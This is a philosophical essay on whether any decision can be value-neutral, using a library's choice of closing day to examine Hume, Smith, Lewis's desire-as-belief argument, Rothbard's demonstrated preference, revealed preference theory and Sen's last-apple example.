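# Do all decisions rest on values, and can any action be value-neutral?

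## The question and the argument behind it

People call a decision value-neutral when it rests on no view about what is good or right or, more loosely, when it favours none of the parties who disagree about such things. A decision can be neutral in the second sense without being neutral in the first. For example, a referee who bases every call on a commitment to fair play may still favour neither team. Philosophers, economists and political writers have argued for over a century about whether any decision can be neutral in either sense. Many of them hold that every practical choice presupposes a preference for one outcome over another, and some infer from this that no person or institution can act neutrally towards people who disagree about how to live. Others reply that the facts are sometimes enough to settle a decision, that an institution can stay out of a dispute by doing nothing, or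 that a fair procedure can treat all sides alike.

A small case raises most of these issues. A town library can afford to open six days a week, so its board must choose which day to close. Some residents are Muslims who gather for prayer on Friday, some are Jews who keep the sabbath from Friday evening to Saturday evening, and some are Christians who go to church on Sunday. Whichever day the board picks, some people lose more than others. If the library closes on Sunday, a churchgoer loses little, but a Jewish resident who works from Monday to Friday has no free day to visit. Closing on Wednesday keeps the library open on all three holy days, but some staff must then work on each of them, and schoolchildren lose an afternoon.

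### Factual and evaluative statements

The dispute starts from a distinction between factual statements, which describe how things are, and evaluative statements, which appraise something as good, bad, right, fair or important. "Fewer people visit the library on Sunday than on any other day" is factual. "The library should open on the days when most people can use it" is evaluative, and it cannot be derived from visitor counts alone. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz, in *Hypothetical value judgements* (2024), counts general laws and statistics as facts, along with particular events. He gives value statements the simple form "P is valuable", where P is a state of affairs or an action. On his account, a value statement also implies a demand, since what is good ought, roughly speaking, to happen.

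Statements about what people value are sometimes mistaken for value judgments. "Most residents think a Sunday closing unfair" includes the word "unfair", but a survey could confirm or refute it, and the person who reports the result need not agree with the residents. Schurz takes this point from the sociologist Max Weber, who defended the value neutrality of social science in 1917. The residents' opinion also does not by itself make the closing unfair.

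The economist Philippe Mongin, in *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics* (2006), offers a two-stage test for value judgements. The first stage is to ask which predicates the statement contains. "The more equal the income distribution, the more just it is" contains "just", and Mongin expects nearly every economist to call it a value judgement. A comparison of income and wealth by the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, contains no such word. He expects economists to split over "People with less than $5 a day are living in a state of poverty". This is understandable, because "poverty" both describes an income and marks it as too low. The second stage is to ask whether the speaker sincerely asserts the statement. An actor who speaks Hamlet's lines makes Hamlet's statement without making Hamlet's judgement, and much the same is true of a librarian who reads out a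 resident's letter of complaint.

Schurz and Mongin disagree about how cleanly the two kinds of statement separate. Schurz thinks that anyone with good will can tell them apart in practice. Mongin thinks that for some economic statements, the two can't be separated even in logic. In the library example, a manager who calls the building "underused" on Sundays is both describing how many people visit and hinting at a remedy.

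A person can accept the fact-value distinction without thinking that values are a matter of taste. Pomona College's *The Fact-Value Distinction* (2022), a set of course notes, explains that David Hume and G. E. Moore both accepted the distinction and held that the senses give us knowledge of facts but not of values. Hume traced values to human desires, while Moore thought that there are facts about value that the senses cannot reach. Crisp's *Fact/value distinction* (1998) lists the metaphysical status of value among the questions still under debate.

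Public bodies do have to deal with the gap between facts and choices. In 1993 the Council of the European Union, in which ministers of the member states make law, adopted rules on working time to protect workers' health and safety. One sentence said that the weekly rest period should in principle include Sunday. The United Kingdom challenged the rules in the European Court of Justice, which annulled that sentence and left the rest in force in *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland v Council* (1996). The Law Gazette reported that the Council had failed to explain why Sunday had more to do with workers' health than any other day of the week. The choice of day stayed with the member states, which could take account of their cultural, ethnic and religious diversity, according to the summary of the case in Law and Pluralism. The judges found only that the Council had given no health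 reason for Sunday, not that none could exist. Still, an argument for having a day of rest does not establish which day it should be, and the library board needs an argument for a particular day.

### Three things called "values"

The word "values" covers at least three different things, and much of the trouble in this subject comes from moving between them without notice.

In the thinnest sense, a value is any ranking of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person or group ranks X above Y. Someone can prefer tea to coffee without calling tea good, and "Ann prefers X to Y" does not mean "X is better than Y". Philosophers and economists disagree about whether such a ranking is a mental judgement or only a pattern in someone's choices. Some writers think this thin notion of value is enough.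 Elliott and Korf's *Values in Science* (2024) reports that Eric Winsberg, for example, treats scientists' values as numerically weighted preferences over outcomes.

People also use "value" to mean a person's view of what is worthwhile and deserves effort and a place in their life. Elliott and Korf cite a definition from psychology that fits this use, in which values are beliefs about desirable ends or conduct that hold across situations, guide choices and are ordered by importance. A traveller's preference for a window seat over an aisle seat is not, alone, a value in this sense.

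People also use the word "values" for moral and political principles, such as equality or religious liberty. Principles concern how people should treat one another, and those who hold them usually think these principles apply to everyone. By contrast, someone may think chess is the finest thing in life without thinking that other people should play it.

Three members of the library board might vote for a Sunday closing for different reasons: one wants to go fishing, another thinks a weekly day of quiet makes for a better life, and the third believes a public body should follow the majority. The minutes would record identical votes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Kenneth Arrow, the economist who proved a theorem about combining individual rankings into a collective one, let a person's ranking of social alternatives depend both on "tastes" in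 personal consumption and on socially directed "values". The difference hardly matters for his purpose, which was to find out what voting rules can do with any set of rankings, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to infer a voter's principles from a vote.

The economist Amartya Sen (1977) made a more general version of this complaint in *Rational Fools*. He objected that in economic theory a person has one preference ordering, which is supposed to reflect his interests, represent his welfare, summarise his idea of what should be done and describe his actual choices. Sen wrote that a person with no use for the distinctions between these four things "must be a bit of a fool".

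"Every decision expresses values" can mean that every decision ranks one action above the others or that every decision rests on principles, and it is easy to mistake the first claim for the second. Herbert Simon (1997), in *Administrative Behavior*, a classic study of how organisations work, uses "decision" for any process, conscious or not, that narrows the possible actions down to one, including the reflex that moves a typist's finger to the right key. If "decision" is defined this broadly, and if selecting an action is enough to rank it first, then every decision expresses a ranking almost by definition.

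Simon then describes the head of a recreation department who never weighs children's health against the prevention of delinquency or the good use of leisure. If the department's programme emphasises athletics for adolescent boys, that objective has an actual weight in practice, whatever the administrator had in mind. This is a good point against officials who plead that they never intended a priority. But Simon establishes only the weight in practice. A critic who concludes that the administrator thinks boys matter more than girls is making a claim about principle, which needs further evidence. The department may have emphasised boys' athletics because only a boys' coach applied for the job. Similarly, the library board's ranking a Sunday closing first does not by itself show that the board holds that Christianity comes first.

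### The argument in five steps

This is the full argument that leads from ordinary choice to the imposition of values. Each step is followed by what a critic would have to show to reject it.

1. Facts alone never settle what to do. A critic would need a case in which factual statements, with no evaluative premise stated or assumed, yield a conclusion about how to act.
2. So every decision rests on a preference. One genuine decision in which the person ranked no option above another would refute this; taking one of two identical tins from a shelf is the usual candidate.
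3. A preference is a value commitment. To deny it, one would have to show that some preferences are bare inclinations, with no view attached that the preferred thing is better or worth having.
4. An action resting on a value commitment is not neutral. This fails if somebody can act on a value and still favour none of the parties or values in dispute.
5. An institution that acts non-neutrally on others imposes its values on them. The critic must find an institution that favours one side and yet makes nobody live by, or bear the costs of, a value judgement that they do not share and have not accepted.

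The opening claim about facts has support in the study of organisations. *Simon and Knight* (Spender, 2024) quotes a passage in which Simon holds that reasoning about what to do needs both values to be achieved, or "should's", and facts about the world, or "is's". His example in *Administrative Behavior* is a town that wants to open a new street. Engineers can establish how smooth, durable and costly each type of pavement is, and can compare the alternative routes. Somebody still has to decide how to weigh speed against safety, what to do about the effect on property values, and which taxpayers will bear the cost.

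Simon's analysis falls well short of showing that the town imposes its values on anyone. The argument needs its later steps to reach that claim, and these depend heavily on what "value" and "neutral" mean. The claim that a preference is a value commitment is nearly trivial if "value commitment" means a ranking, but far from trivial if it means a principle. If "neutral" means resting on no values, then an action that rests on a value is not neutral by definition. But a resident who complains that the library is not neutral usually means that the board has taken a side. Political philosophers have several ways of testing for that, based on a policy's aim, its justification, its effects or its treatment of each party.

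The argument may therefore equivocate. Each step might be true on some reading of its words, but if no single reading makes all the steps true, the conclusion does not follow. A defender can avoid this problem by giving each word one meaning throughout, but must then argue for steps that seemed to need no argument when the words had weaker meanings.

### Resting on values and imposing them

The phrase "rests on values" can mean different things. In *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, the philosopher Zina Ward distinguishes four ways a choice can be value-laden. Values may justify the choice, or they may motivate the person who makes it. Someone's values may also causally influence the choice, even if they don't motivate the chooser. Finally, the choice may help or harm goods that people call values, such as health or community.

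A Sunday closing at the library might be value-laden in any of these ways. Concern for the largest number of readers might justify it, even if the board was actually moved by the chair's love of fishing. Legislators might long ago have set a high rate of Sunday pay to protect the Christian sabbath, and the board, unaware of this, might have chosen the cheapest rota. The legislators' religious values would then have shaped the decision without motivating anyone who made it. The closing will also affect some residents' access to books, whatever led to it. Ward argues that many disagreements about values in science are only apparent, because one author asserts that a choice is value-laden in one of these ways and another denies that it is value-laden in a different way.

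A decision can rest on a value without imposing it, because imposing depends on what the people affected have accepted. If the board first asks residents how it should choose, everyone, including those who keep Saturday, might agree that the library should close on its quietest day, which the counts show is Sunday. The decision then rests on the value of serving the greatest number, and the people who lose by it have accepted that value. If the board instead closes the library on Sunday because its members believe that nobody should work or read novels on the Lord's day, the Jewish resident loses her one free day at the library for the sake of a belief that is not hers. In that case it is natural to say that the board has imposed its values on her.

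The difficult cases lie between these. Suppose the board counts visitors, consults nobody, and closes on Sunday to serve the greatest number. The same resident still loses that day. If she thinks that deciding by headcount is unfair to a small minority, she is disadvantaged by a value judgement she rejects, even though nobody on the board considered religion.

The US Supreme Court considered a similar burden in *Braunfeld v. Brown* (1961). A Pennsylvania statute of 1959 made it a crime to sell clothing, home furnishings and certain other goods at retail on Sundays. Orthodox Jewish merchants in Philadelphia, whose faith required them to close from nightfall on Friday to nightfall on Saturday, therefore had to stay closed longer than competitors who closed only on Sunday. They sued and lost. In the prevailing view, the law did not make any of their religious practices unlawful; it regulated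 a secular activity and made practicing their religion "more expensive". Justice Stewart disagreed, calling the burden "a cruel choice" that no state could constitutionally demand, as JTA's *U.S. Supreme Court Upholds Blue Laws Banning Trading on Sundays* reported.

The judges disagreed about what sort of burden the law placed on the merchants and whether the constitution allowed it, but nobody in this exchange denied that the burden existed. Their ruling does not settle whether the law was neutral, since a court can uphold a law without finding it neutral in every sense. It does show how much can depend on whether one describes a burden as a price or as an imposition.

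### Who has a stake in the answer

The question matters to policy advisers. According to a book summary from Carleton University, they learn from mainstream social science to keep their work as free of values as possible, but then have to work out what should be done, which is a question about values. Advisers who evade this conflict, according to the summary, smuggle unexamined values into their analysis.

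In regulation, the same dispute centres on cost-benefit analysis, which adds up a rule's expected gains and losses. In The Hastings Center's *A Guided Tour through Inevitable Value Judgments*, Brian Mannix defends the practice as a largely objective way to identify the public's values, while Adam Finkel objects that it covertly depends on values itself. If Finkel is right, an official cannot justify a rule by its net benefit alone.

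Judges have to decide whether a law like Pennsylvania's takes a side or merely happens to burden some people more than others, and litigants expect the judges themselves to take no side. Managers face the same problem less formally. A shop manager who draws up the Sunday rota, or a chief executive whose staff press for a statement on a political question, may want to say that the company takes no position. That answer is never true if all five steps of the argument hold, and the executive would do better to say openly which values the company serves. If any step fails, the answer may sometimes be true, and staff and customers can reasonably ask whether it is true in this case.

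## Why facts alone may not settle what to do

The idea that facts alone never settle what to do goes back to two claims by David Hume, one about logical inference and one about motivation. People often treat them as a single claim.

### Hume's two claims

In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume wrote that in every system of morality he had read, the author moves without notice from statements joined by "is" to statements joined by "ought". Since "ought" expresses a new relation, Hume wanted an explanation of how it could be deduced from statements of a different kind, which seemed to him "altogether inconceivable". Scholars disagree about whether he meant to rule out every such inference or only to point out a difficulty that a careful writer might overcome. On the usual reading, a valid argument for "the library ought to close on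 Sunday" needs at least one premise about what ought to happen or what is worth having.

Promises look like an exception. John Searle argued in 1964 that "Jones ought to pay Smith five dollars" follows in a few steps from the fact that Jones said "I promise to pay you five dollars" in ordinary circumstances. Critics usually reply that the derivation works only for someone who already accepts that people should keep promises. An anthropologist could report that Jones had made a promise under his community's rules and still think those rules foolish.

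The claim about motivation comes from an earlier section of the *Treatise*, *Of the influencing motives of the will*, where Hume argues that neither of the two kinds of reasoning he recognises moves anyone by itself. Mathematical reasoning deals with relations between ideas, and a merchant totals an account only because he wants to know what sum will pay the debt. Reasoning from experience discovers causes and effects, but learning that one thing causes another doesn't move us if we are indifferent to both. The impulse to act comes from a "passion", Hume's word for desires and aversions as well as emotions, and reason only directs that impulse.

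Hume concluded that a desire is unreasonable only when it comes with a false belief. For example, I stop longing for a fruit once you convince me that it tastes bad. But if a man is not mistaken about the facts or the means to his ends, his preferences are not unreasonable, even if he would rather see the world end than suffer a scratched finger. Hume also thought that some passions, such as benevolence and the love of life, are so calm that people mistake them for reason, so an official who applies a rule without noticing any emotion may still be acting on one.

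A person can accept one of these claims and reject the other. Someone might think that no "ought" follows from plain facts, but that anyone who grasps a moral truth will feel some motivation to act on it. Someone else might think that the facts about suffering entail a duty to relieve it, but that a callous person could understand the proof and still do nothing.

Facts might settle what a person has good reason to do, or they might settle what she actually does. Ward's contrast between values that justify a choice and values that motivate it applies to reasons as well. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, Galahad sticks pins in the Paraguayan flag because he hates Paraguayans. His hatred explains the act but doesn't justify it. The five-step argument infers that every decision rests on a preference, which is a claim about what moves people, so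 it needs Hume's view of motivation. The is-ought claim is not enough, because it shows at most that a complete justification contains an evaluative premise, and many people make decisions without a complete justification.

### Two patients who agree on the facts

Decision theory makes the gap between facts and choices easy to see. It assigns each outcome a number, called its utility, that represents how highly a person ranks it. To find an option's expected utility, you multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. In the textbook chapter *Decision Theory*, Titelbaum does the same with money. A bet that pays $1 if some statement is true, and nothing otherwise, has an expected value of $1 times the probability of the statement.

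Suppose that two patients have the same leg injury. Surgery gives each of them a 0.9 chance of full recovery, which both rate at 1, and a 0.1 chance of death, which both rate at 0. Without surgery, each will certainly have a limp. For both of them, the expected utility of surgery is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

One patient rates life with the limp at 0.95, which means she would give it up for a gamble between recovery and death only if the chance of recovery were above 95%. The other rates it at 0.8, so he would take the gamble at any chance above 80%. She therefore refuses and he accepts, although they agree about every probability and medical outcome and neither has made an arithmetic error.

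The facts still matter a great deal. If a new technique cut the risk of death to 3%, surgery would score 0.97 and both patients would accept. If the risk were 25%, both would refuse. In either case the surgeon might say that the numbers had settled the matter, and in ordinary conversation nobody would object, but the numbers are enough only because both patients' ratings happen to fall on the same side of surgery's score. I suspect facts so often seem to be enough because everyone involved shares a ranking, so nobody needs to mention it.

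Sometimes the patients will disagree about a fact, namely what it is like to live with a limp, and talking with people who limp might bring their ratings together. But they could still disagree if both had limped for a year and knew exactly what it is like, because one cares more about mountain walking and the other about living to see her children grow up. A philosopher who believes in truths about value might say that one of them is weighing these things wrongly, but that mistake would be about value, and more medical data would not reveal it.

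### Smith's argument from direction of fit

The surgery example treats beliefs and ratings as different kinds of thing. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, Smith (1987) defended that division and argued that nobody acts for a reason without a desire. His argument relies on the idea of direction of fit, which Elizabeth Anscombe had illustrated in 1957. In her example, a man shops with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's record doesn't match the basket, the mistake is in the record, but if the shopping list doesn't match, the mistake is in what the man bought. Beliefs are like the detective's record because they are supposed to match the world, while desires are like the shopping list because the person who has them tries to make the world match them.

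The argument has three premises:

1. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. To be in a state that the world must fit is to have a desire.

It follows that every motivating reason includes a desire. The desire also needs a belief, because a man who wants water will not turn on the tap unless he thinks water will come out.

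The premise about goals is hard to deny, since giving a person's reason for acting involves saying what she was trying to do. For the other two premises, Smith replaced the metaphor of fit with an account of how beliefs and desires behave. A belief that it is raining tends to disappear when the person sees that it is not, whereas a desire for the garden to be watered tends to persist when she sees that the garden is dry, and disposes her to fetch the hose.

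This makes "desire" a very broad term. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have used the term "pro attitudes" to group wishing never to have been born, preferring mangoes to peaches and aiming to conquer the world, and they dispute whether these are one mental state or many. If any state that disposes a person to bring something about counts as a desire, then a man who visits a tedious aunt purely from duty desires to visit her. This reading makes Smith's conclusion easier to accept but less informative. It doesn't show, for example, that the man's desire expresses his values.

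Smith's argument also has a gap. Suppose a nurse believes that it would be good for a patient to be comfortable. When she sees that he is uncomfortable, she keeps this belief, because she never believed that he was comfortable. The same belief might dispose her to fetch a pillow. It would then behave like both a belief about what is good and a desire for the patient's comfort, and Smith's account of the two states doesn't rule this out. Philip Pettit (1987), in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation*, credited Smith with clarifying the debate, but thought that he had missed its central issue and had not settled it in Hume's favour.

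### Desires that come from reasons

Thomas Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), accepted that a desire accompanies every intentional action but denied that the desire always explains it. Some desires, like hunger, come over us, while others we form because we see a reason. A woman who has just eaten a large lunch may go out to buy food for tomorrow, wanting to buy it only because she recognises that she will need it. On Nagel's view, that recognition explains both the shopping and the desire.

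In papers from the late 1970s, John McDowell argued that how a person sees her situation could explain what she does. A kind guest at a party notices someone standing alone and ill at ease, and sees this as a reason to go over. For McDowell, that could explain why she goes, without a separate desire to be helpful. He thought that another guest who claims to see the same thing but feels no reason to act has not fully seen it.

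T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), gave judgements about reasons the central role. A thirsty man who wants a glass of water normally sees the relief it would bring as a reason to drink, and for Scanlon this judgement explains most of what people attribute to the desire. Alex Gregory goes further. According to McCormack (2023), Gregory holds that a desire to do something is a belief that one has a normative reason to do it, while a rival group of philosophers compares desire to a perception of something as good.

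If Nagel, McDowell or Scanlon is right, desire explains much less than Hume thought. But I don't think any of them refutes the claim that facts alone never settle what to do. "She will need food tomorrow" is a fact. "Her need tomorrow is a reason to shop today" is a further claim, which someone who cared only about the present could reject while accepting the fact. Scanlon's thirsty man likewise makes an evaluative judgement about what counts in favour of drinking.

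McDowell is harder to answer, because he doubted that we can split what the kind guest sees into a neutral description and a separate evaluation. If he was right, seeing the situation correctly may settle what she should do. But what she sees is not a fact in the five-step argument's sense, since no purely factual description would capture it. All three philosophers replace desire with some kind of evaluative belief or perception, which does not refute the first step.

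The replacement still matters for the rest of the argument, because judgements about reasons may be true or false. For example, a library board that gives extra weight to access for a small minority might be correct about what fairness requires.

### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

David Lewis tried to show that beliefs about what is good could not take the place of desires. In *Desire as Belief* (1988), he imagines a vote on a new colleague. You would enjoy working with Neiss and want nothing to do with Meane, but you vote for Meane, who is slightly better at philosophy, because you believe that this would be good, all things considered. Lewis answers, much as Hume might have, that you still acted on a desire, even though a belief seems to have overruled your desires. He distinguishes "warm" desires from "cold" ones, and counts wanting to hire the best candidate as a cold one.

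He then turned his opponent's view into a formula. Let A be any proposition, such as "Meane gets the job", and let Å, pronounced "A-halo", be the proposition that A is good. C measures how strongly a rational person believes something, from 0 to 1, and V measures how strongly she desires it. The desire-as-belief thesis states that, for every A,

V(A) = C(Å).

Lewis's original proof was complicated, but he gave a simpler one in a 1996 sequel (Hájek and Pettit 2004, *Desire Beyond Belief*). The simpler proof runs as follows.

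1. Suppose the person learns that A is true. Her belief in Å changes to C(Å|A), the probability of Å given A. The thesis must still hold, so her desire for A must now equal C(Å|A).
2. Learning A should not change how much she desires A. V(A) already measures how good things would be if A were true.
3. Her desire for A was C(Å) before she learned A and is C(Å|A) afterwards, and it has not changed. Therefore C(Å|A) = C(Å).

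The last equation is the independence condition. Christian Piller's *Doing What Is Best* puts it as "nothing can be evidence for its own goodness". The condition is implausible. In Piller's example, John stays away from parties unless he feels cheerful, and when he is cheerful, any party he attends goes well. His arrival is therefore evidence that his arrival is a good thing.

Ordinary learning can also break the condition. Suppose someone thinks that A and Å are independent and that each is as likely as not. She gives a probability of 1/4 to each of four cases: both are true, only A is true, only Å is true, or neither is. C(Å) and C(Å|A) are both 1/2, so she satisfies the condition. A reliable friend then tells her that at least one of the two is true. This rules out the last case and leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. C(Å) rises to 2/3, because Å is true in two of the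 three remaining cases. A is also true in two of them, but Å is true in only one of those two, so C(Å|A) is still 1/2. She has updated her beliefs in the standard way, by conditional probability, and now violates the condition. The standard way of updating and the desire-as-belief thesis therefore can't both be right, and Lewis rejected the thesis.

### Replies to Lewis

*Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List 2009) describes the result as a clash between three claims: a person always desires something exactly as strongly as she believes it is desirable; learning that it is true never changes how strongly she desires it; and whether it is true is sometimes correlated with whether it is desirable. Any two of these claims are consistent, so the replies differ mainly in which one they reject or revise.

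In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) replaced the first with the proposal that a rational person desires a thing to the extent of its expected goodness. He argued that both Hume's followers and their opponents should accept this. In the surgery example, the value of 0.9 is an average over a very good outcome and a very bad one, not a 90% confidence that surgery is good.

A case in Bradley and Stefánsson's *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (2016) supports Broome's change. Two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and equally certain about Bob, yet saving both seems about twice as desirable as saving one. If desire equalled belief in goodness, you would need to be almost 200% certain that saving both is good. This objection seems to me more damaging to the simple thesis than Lewis's, since it needs no assumption about how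 desires change. But allowing degrees of goodness does not by itself answer Lewis's objection, because he extended his proof to cover them. Bradley and Stefánsson find that Broome's thesis is consistent with decision theory as long as the contents of propositions about value are not fixed.

They also reject the assumption that learning A leaves the desire for A unchanged. In the version of decision theory that Lewis used, V is usually taken to measure how welcome a piece of news would be. Once someone is sure that she will survive the day, she gains nothing from hearing it, so her desire to survive, in this sense, falls to neutral.

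Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, proved a stronger version of Lewis's result but also found ways around it. One is to define desire causally, by the good that A would bring about rather than by how welcome the news of A would be. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, replied that Lewis's argument still works in some versions of causal decision theory, and that the version that blocks it is objectionable on other grounds. Byrne and Hájek also suggested that an opponent of Hume could deny that decision theory can express the opponent's view. That would protect the view from Lewis's proof, but its defenders would then have to state it precisely in some other way.

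Hájek and Pettit let the meaning of "good" depend partly on the state of mind of the person judging. Å, the claim that A is good, can then become a different proposition when that person's beliefs change, so Lewis's proof, which keeps Å fixed, no longer applies. Lewis had anticipated this move and thought it too easy, because nothing would then make Å the claim that A is *objectively* good. Hájek and Pettit reply that the move succeeds even if it is easy.

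The five-step argument does not depend on Lewis's result. The beliefs in his formula are already about what is good, so even a complete defence of desire as belief would not produce a decision from facts alone. Such a defence would not necessarily be a problem for Hume's followers either. Bradley and Stefánsson read the thesis as a claim about what rationality requires, and quote Smith's 1987 remark that a Humean can accept that certain beliefs and desires rationally ought to go together. Hume himself allowed less, since he thought reason could criticise a desire only when it involved a false belief. Smith has kept working on whether reason can do more. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem* (2024), he rejects the answer he gave in his earlier book and looks for a better one in the nature of agency.

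## What choices reveal about preferences

If Smith's argument works, a desire lies behind everything people do for a reason. But the second step of the five-step argument requires a preference, which ranks one option above another, and a person can want a glass of water without comparing it with anything. Some economists deny this gap between desire and preference. They hold that acting means taking one option and giving up others, and that people who take an option show that they rank it above the ones they gave up. On this view, nobody could decide anything without a preference.

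### Mises and Rothbard

Ludwig von Mises, a leading economist of the Austrian school, held an uncompromising version of this view. In *Human Action* (1949), he wrote that every action agrees perfectly with the actor's scale of values. He thought the scale does not exist apart from what people do and is only a device for interpreting their actions, so no action could ever conflict with it. In *Theory and History* (1957), he added that whenever someone must choose between two things, the decision "is a judgment of value", whatever grammatical form it takes.

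Mises did not keep to this strictly. He also called value judgments the springs of human action, and he allowed that a man may prefer a starry sky to a starless one although he can do nothing about it. No action shows that preference, so it must be in the man's mind. Mises needs preferences to be mental if they are to explain why people act. But actions are guaranteed to match preferences only if preferences are a way of describing actions.

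Murray Rothbard, a follower of Mises, named the principle "demonstrated preference" in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* (1956). If a man spends an hour at a concert rather than a movie, Rothbard deduces that the man ranked the concert higher. If he pays five dollars for a shirt, he preferred the shirt to anything else he could have done with the money.

The economist Alan Sweezy had already objected to this way of reasoning. He criticized Irving Fisher's statement that "each individual acts as he desires." Since the only evidence for the desire is the action, Sweezy argued, the statement means only that "each individual acts as he acts." Rothbard replied that human action differs from the motion of stones and planets because it has a purpose. He argued that we know before observing anybody that an action has some desire behind it, and can then use the action to find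 out what that desire is.

This answers part of the complaint. "People act from desires" is more than a repetition, since nothing similar is true of a stone. But Rothbard's deductions about particular people are still a problem. If the man had gone to the movie, Rothbard would have deduced the opposite ranking just as confidently. Rothbard also refused to check by asking people, because they may lie, and may value things differently when they talk than when they choose. If the man had misread the listings and thought the cinema was closed, he might have preferred the movie all along, and Rothbard's method would not reveal the mistake.

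Rothbard held that an action reveals only part of a person's scale of preferences at that moment, and that the scale may be different an hour later. This limit makes the deduction safer, but it also means that we can't infer from someone's choice to attend a concert tonight what they would prefer tomorrow night. Megger (2024) reassesses the concept and finds that it cannot support the conclusions that Rothbard and his followers drew about welfare, monopoly and public goods.

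Rothbard's introduction also contains the phrase "choice reflects values, that is, individual preferences". This combines the second and third steps of the five-step argument, which are distinct because the concert-goer may have no view about whether music is worth more than film.

### Reading a ranking from many choices

In 1938, Paul Samuelson sought to rid economics of utility, which most economists thought nobody could measure, and to work from observable choices instead, as Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*. Later economists reversed this aim, turning his idea into tools for constructing a utility function from people's choices. Because this approach, known as revealed preference theory, looks at how someone chooses from many different menus, or sets of available options, it can fail in a way that Rothbard's deduction cannot.

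A choice function, c, gives the option c(A) that a person takes from each menu A. The main consistency condition, which Sen calls property α, is this:

If every option in A is also in B, and c(B) is in A, then c(A) = c(B).

Suppose a library offers a reader a novel, a biography and an atlas, and she takes the novel. If somebody else has borrowed the atlas, she should still take the novel, because she has lost only an option she did not want.

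Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, state the central result that a person's choices fit a single ranking if and only if they satisfy this condition. One direction is easy to prove, because someone who always takes the highest-ranked option available will not change her choice when a lower-ranked one disappears. Proving the other direction takes three steps.

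1. Rank x above y whenever the person takes x from the menu that contains only x and y.
2. Suppose she takes x from some larger menu. By the condition, she also takes x from every pair made up of x and another option on that menu. So x ranks above everything else on the menu.
3. The ranking cannot go round in a circle. If x ranks above y and y above z, then she cannot take y from a menu of all three, since she would then take y over x. She cannot take z either, since she would then take z over y. She must take x, and by the condition she takes x over z.

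This version assumes that she always settles on one option. If she may find several acceptable, a ranking also requires property β. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates β with friends who find two nearby restaurants equally acceptable and then discover that they have a car. Under β, if one of the two is still acceptable once they consider more distant restaurants, so is the other. Together, α and β are equivalent to the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which someone who ever chooses X when Y is available never chooses Y while rejecting X when both are available.

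Rothbard objected to this approach because it assumes that the ranking stays the same from one choice to the next. He was right that a person whose tastes change is not irrational, but unless we assume some stability, no set of choices could count against the claim that the choices reflect a ranking.

A ranking that fits someone's choices may still be a poor guide to what is in their mind. Rubinstein and Salant imagine an employer who receives two candidates' files in alphabetical order and picks candidate A. An observer concludes that the employer thinks A is better, but the employer never read the files and prefers whichever is on top. They also imagine a man who, through some fault in his "operating system", always does what makes him least happy. His choices satisfy the consistency condition, but the ranking they reveal is the reverse of his real one.

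Mistaken beliefs also make it harder to infer preferences from choices. In an example that Beck takes from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. Anyone who concludes that she likes wasabi by the spoonful will mispredict what she eats next. To infer her preference, we need to know what she thought she was choosing.

### The last apple

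Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that even a complete record of someone's choices cannot show whether they are consistent. His best-known example is a guest at a dinner table. When the fruit basket holds one apple, she takes nothing, because it would be rude to take the last one. When it holds two, she takes one. In the notation that Bossert and Suzumura (2008) use in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, x is taking nothing, y is one apple and z is the other:

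C({x, y}) = {x} and C({x, y, z}) = {y}.

These choices violate property α because she takes y from the larger menu but leaves it on the smaller one, where it is still available. Her choice from the smaller menu implies that she ranks taking nothing above taking the apple, and her choice from the larger menu implies the reverse, so no single ranking of x, y and z fits both.

Her behaviour would not seem odd to anyone who knows about table manners. Sen concluded that we cannot tell whether a pattern of choice is consistent without referring to something outside it, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. In another of his examples, someone would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay at home if offered a choice of tea or cocaine. He stays away because of what he infers about the acquaintance's home from the offer of cocaine, not because of a rule of manners.

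A traveller in Rubinstein and Salant's chapter violates the condition even though no norm or new information influences her. She first crosses out every hotel that has fewer stars and a higher price than another hotel on the list, and then applies a more complicated rule to the rest. Suppose that hotel B eliminates hotel C, and that her second rule favours A over B but C over A. Offered all three, she crosses out C and takes A. Offered only A and C, she takes C. Her method is systematic, but no single ranking of the hotels produces both choices. Someone who says that her decision "rests on a preference" has to mean that it rests on the rules she applies.

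Bossert and Suzumura try to preserve the guest's ranking in the apple case by including the norm in the model. They list the options that the norm forbids on each menu, and require only that the person choose the best of what remains. When the basket holds a single apple, the norm forbids taking it, so taking nothing is the only permitted option. The guest can therefore rank an apple above nothing throughout. This is a problem for Rothbard, who would have deduced from her empty plate that she preferred to go without.

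However, this repair needs independent evidence of the norm. Bossert and Suzumura's formalism allows almost any list of prohibitions, as long as every menu has at least one permitted option. An economist could declare that the norm forbids everything on each menu except what the person took, and any behaviour would then fit the theory. They do not recommend such norms, but the choice function doesn't show why "don't take the last apple" is a better explanation. To see that, we have to know about table manners.

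### Redescribing the options

Another reply is that Sen described the guest's options in too little detail. Neumann (2007) argues in *Choosing and Describing* that a description should include every feature that matters to the decision. "Taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving one" are then different options. The guest rejects the first and accepts the second, so she never reverses a ranking. Neumann adds that this does not build a norm into the description, since it is a fact that an apple is the last one. He acknowledges that the resulting notion of consistency is "less aggressive" than the original.

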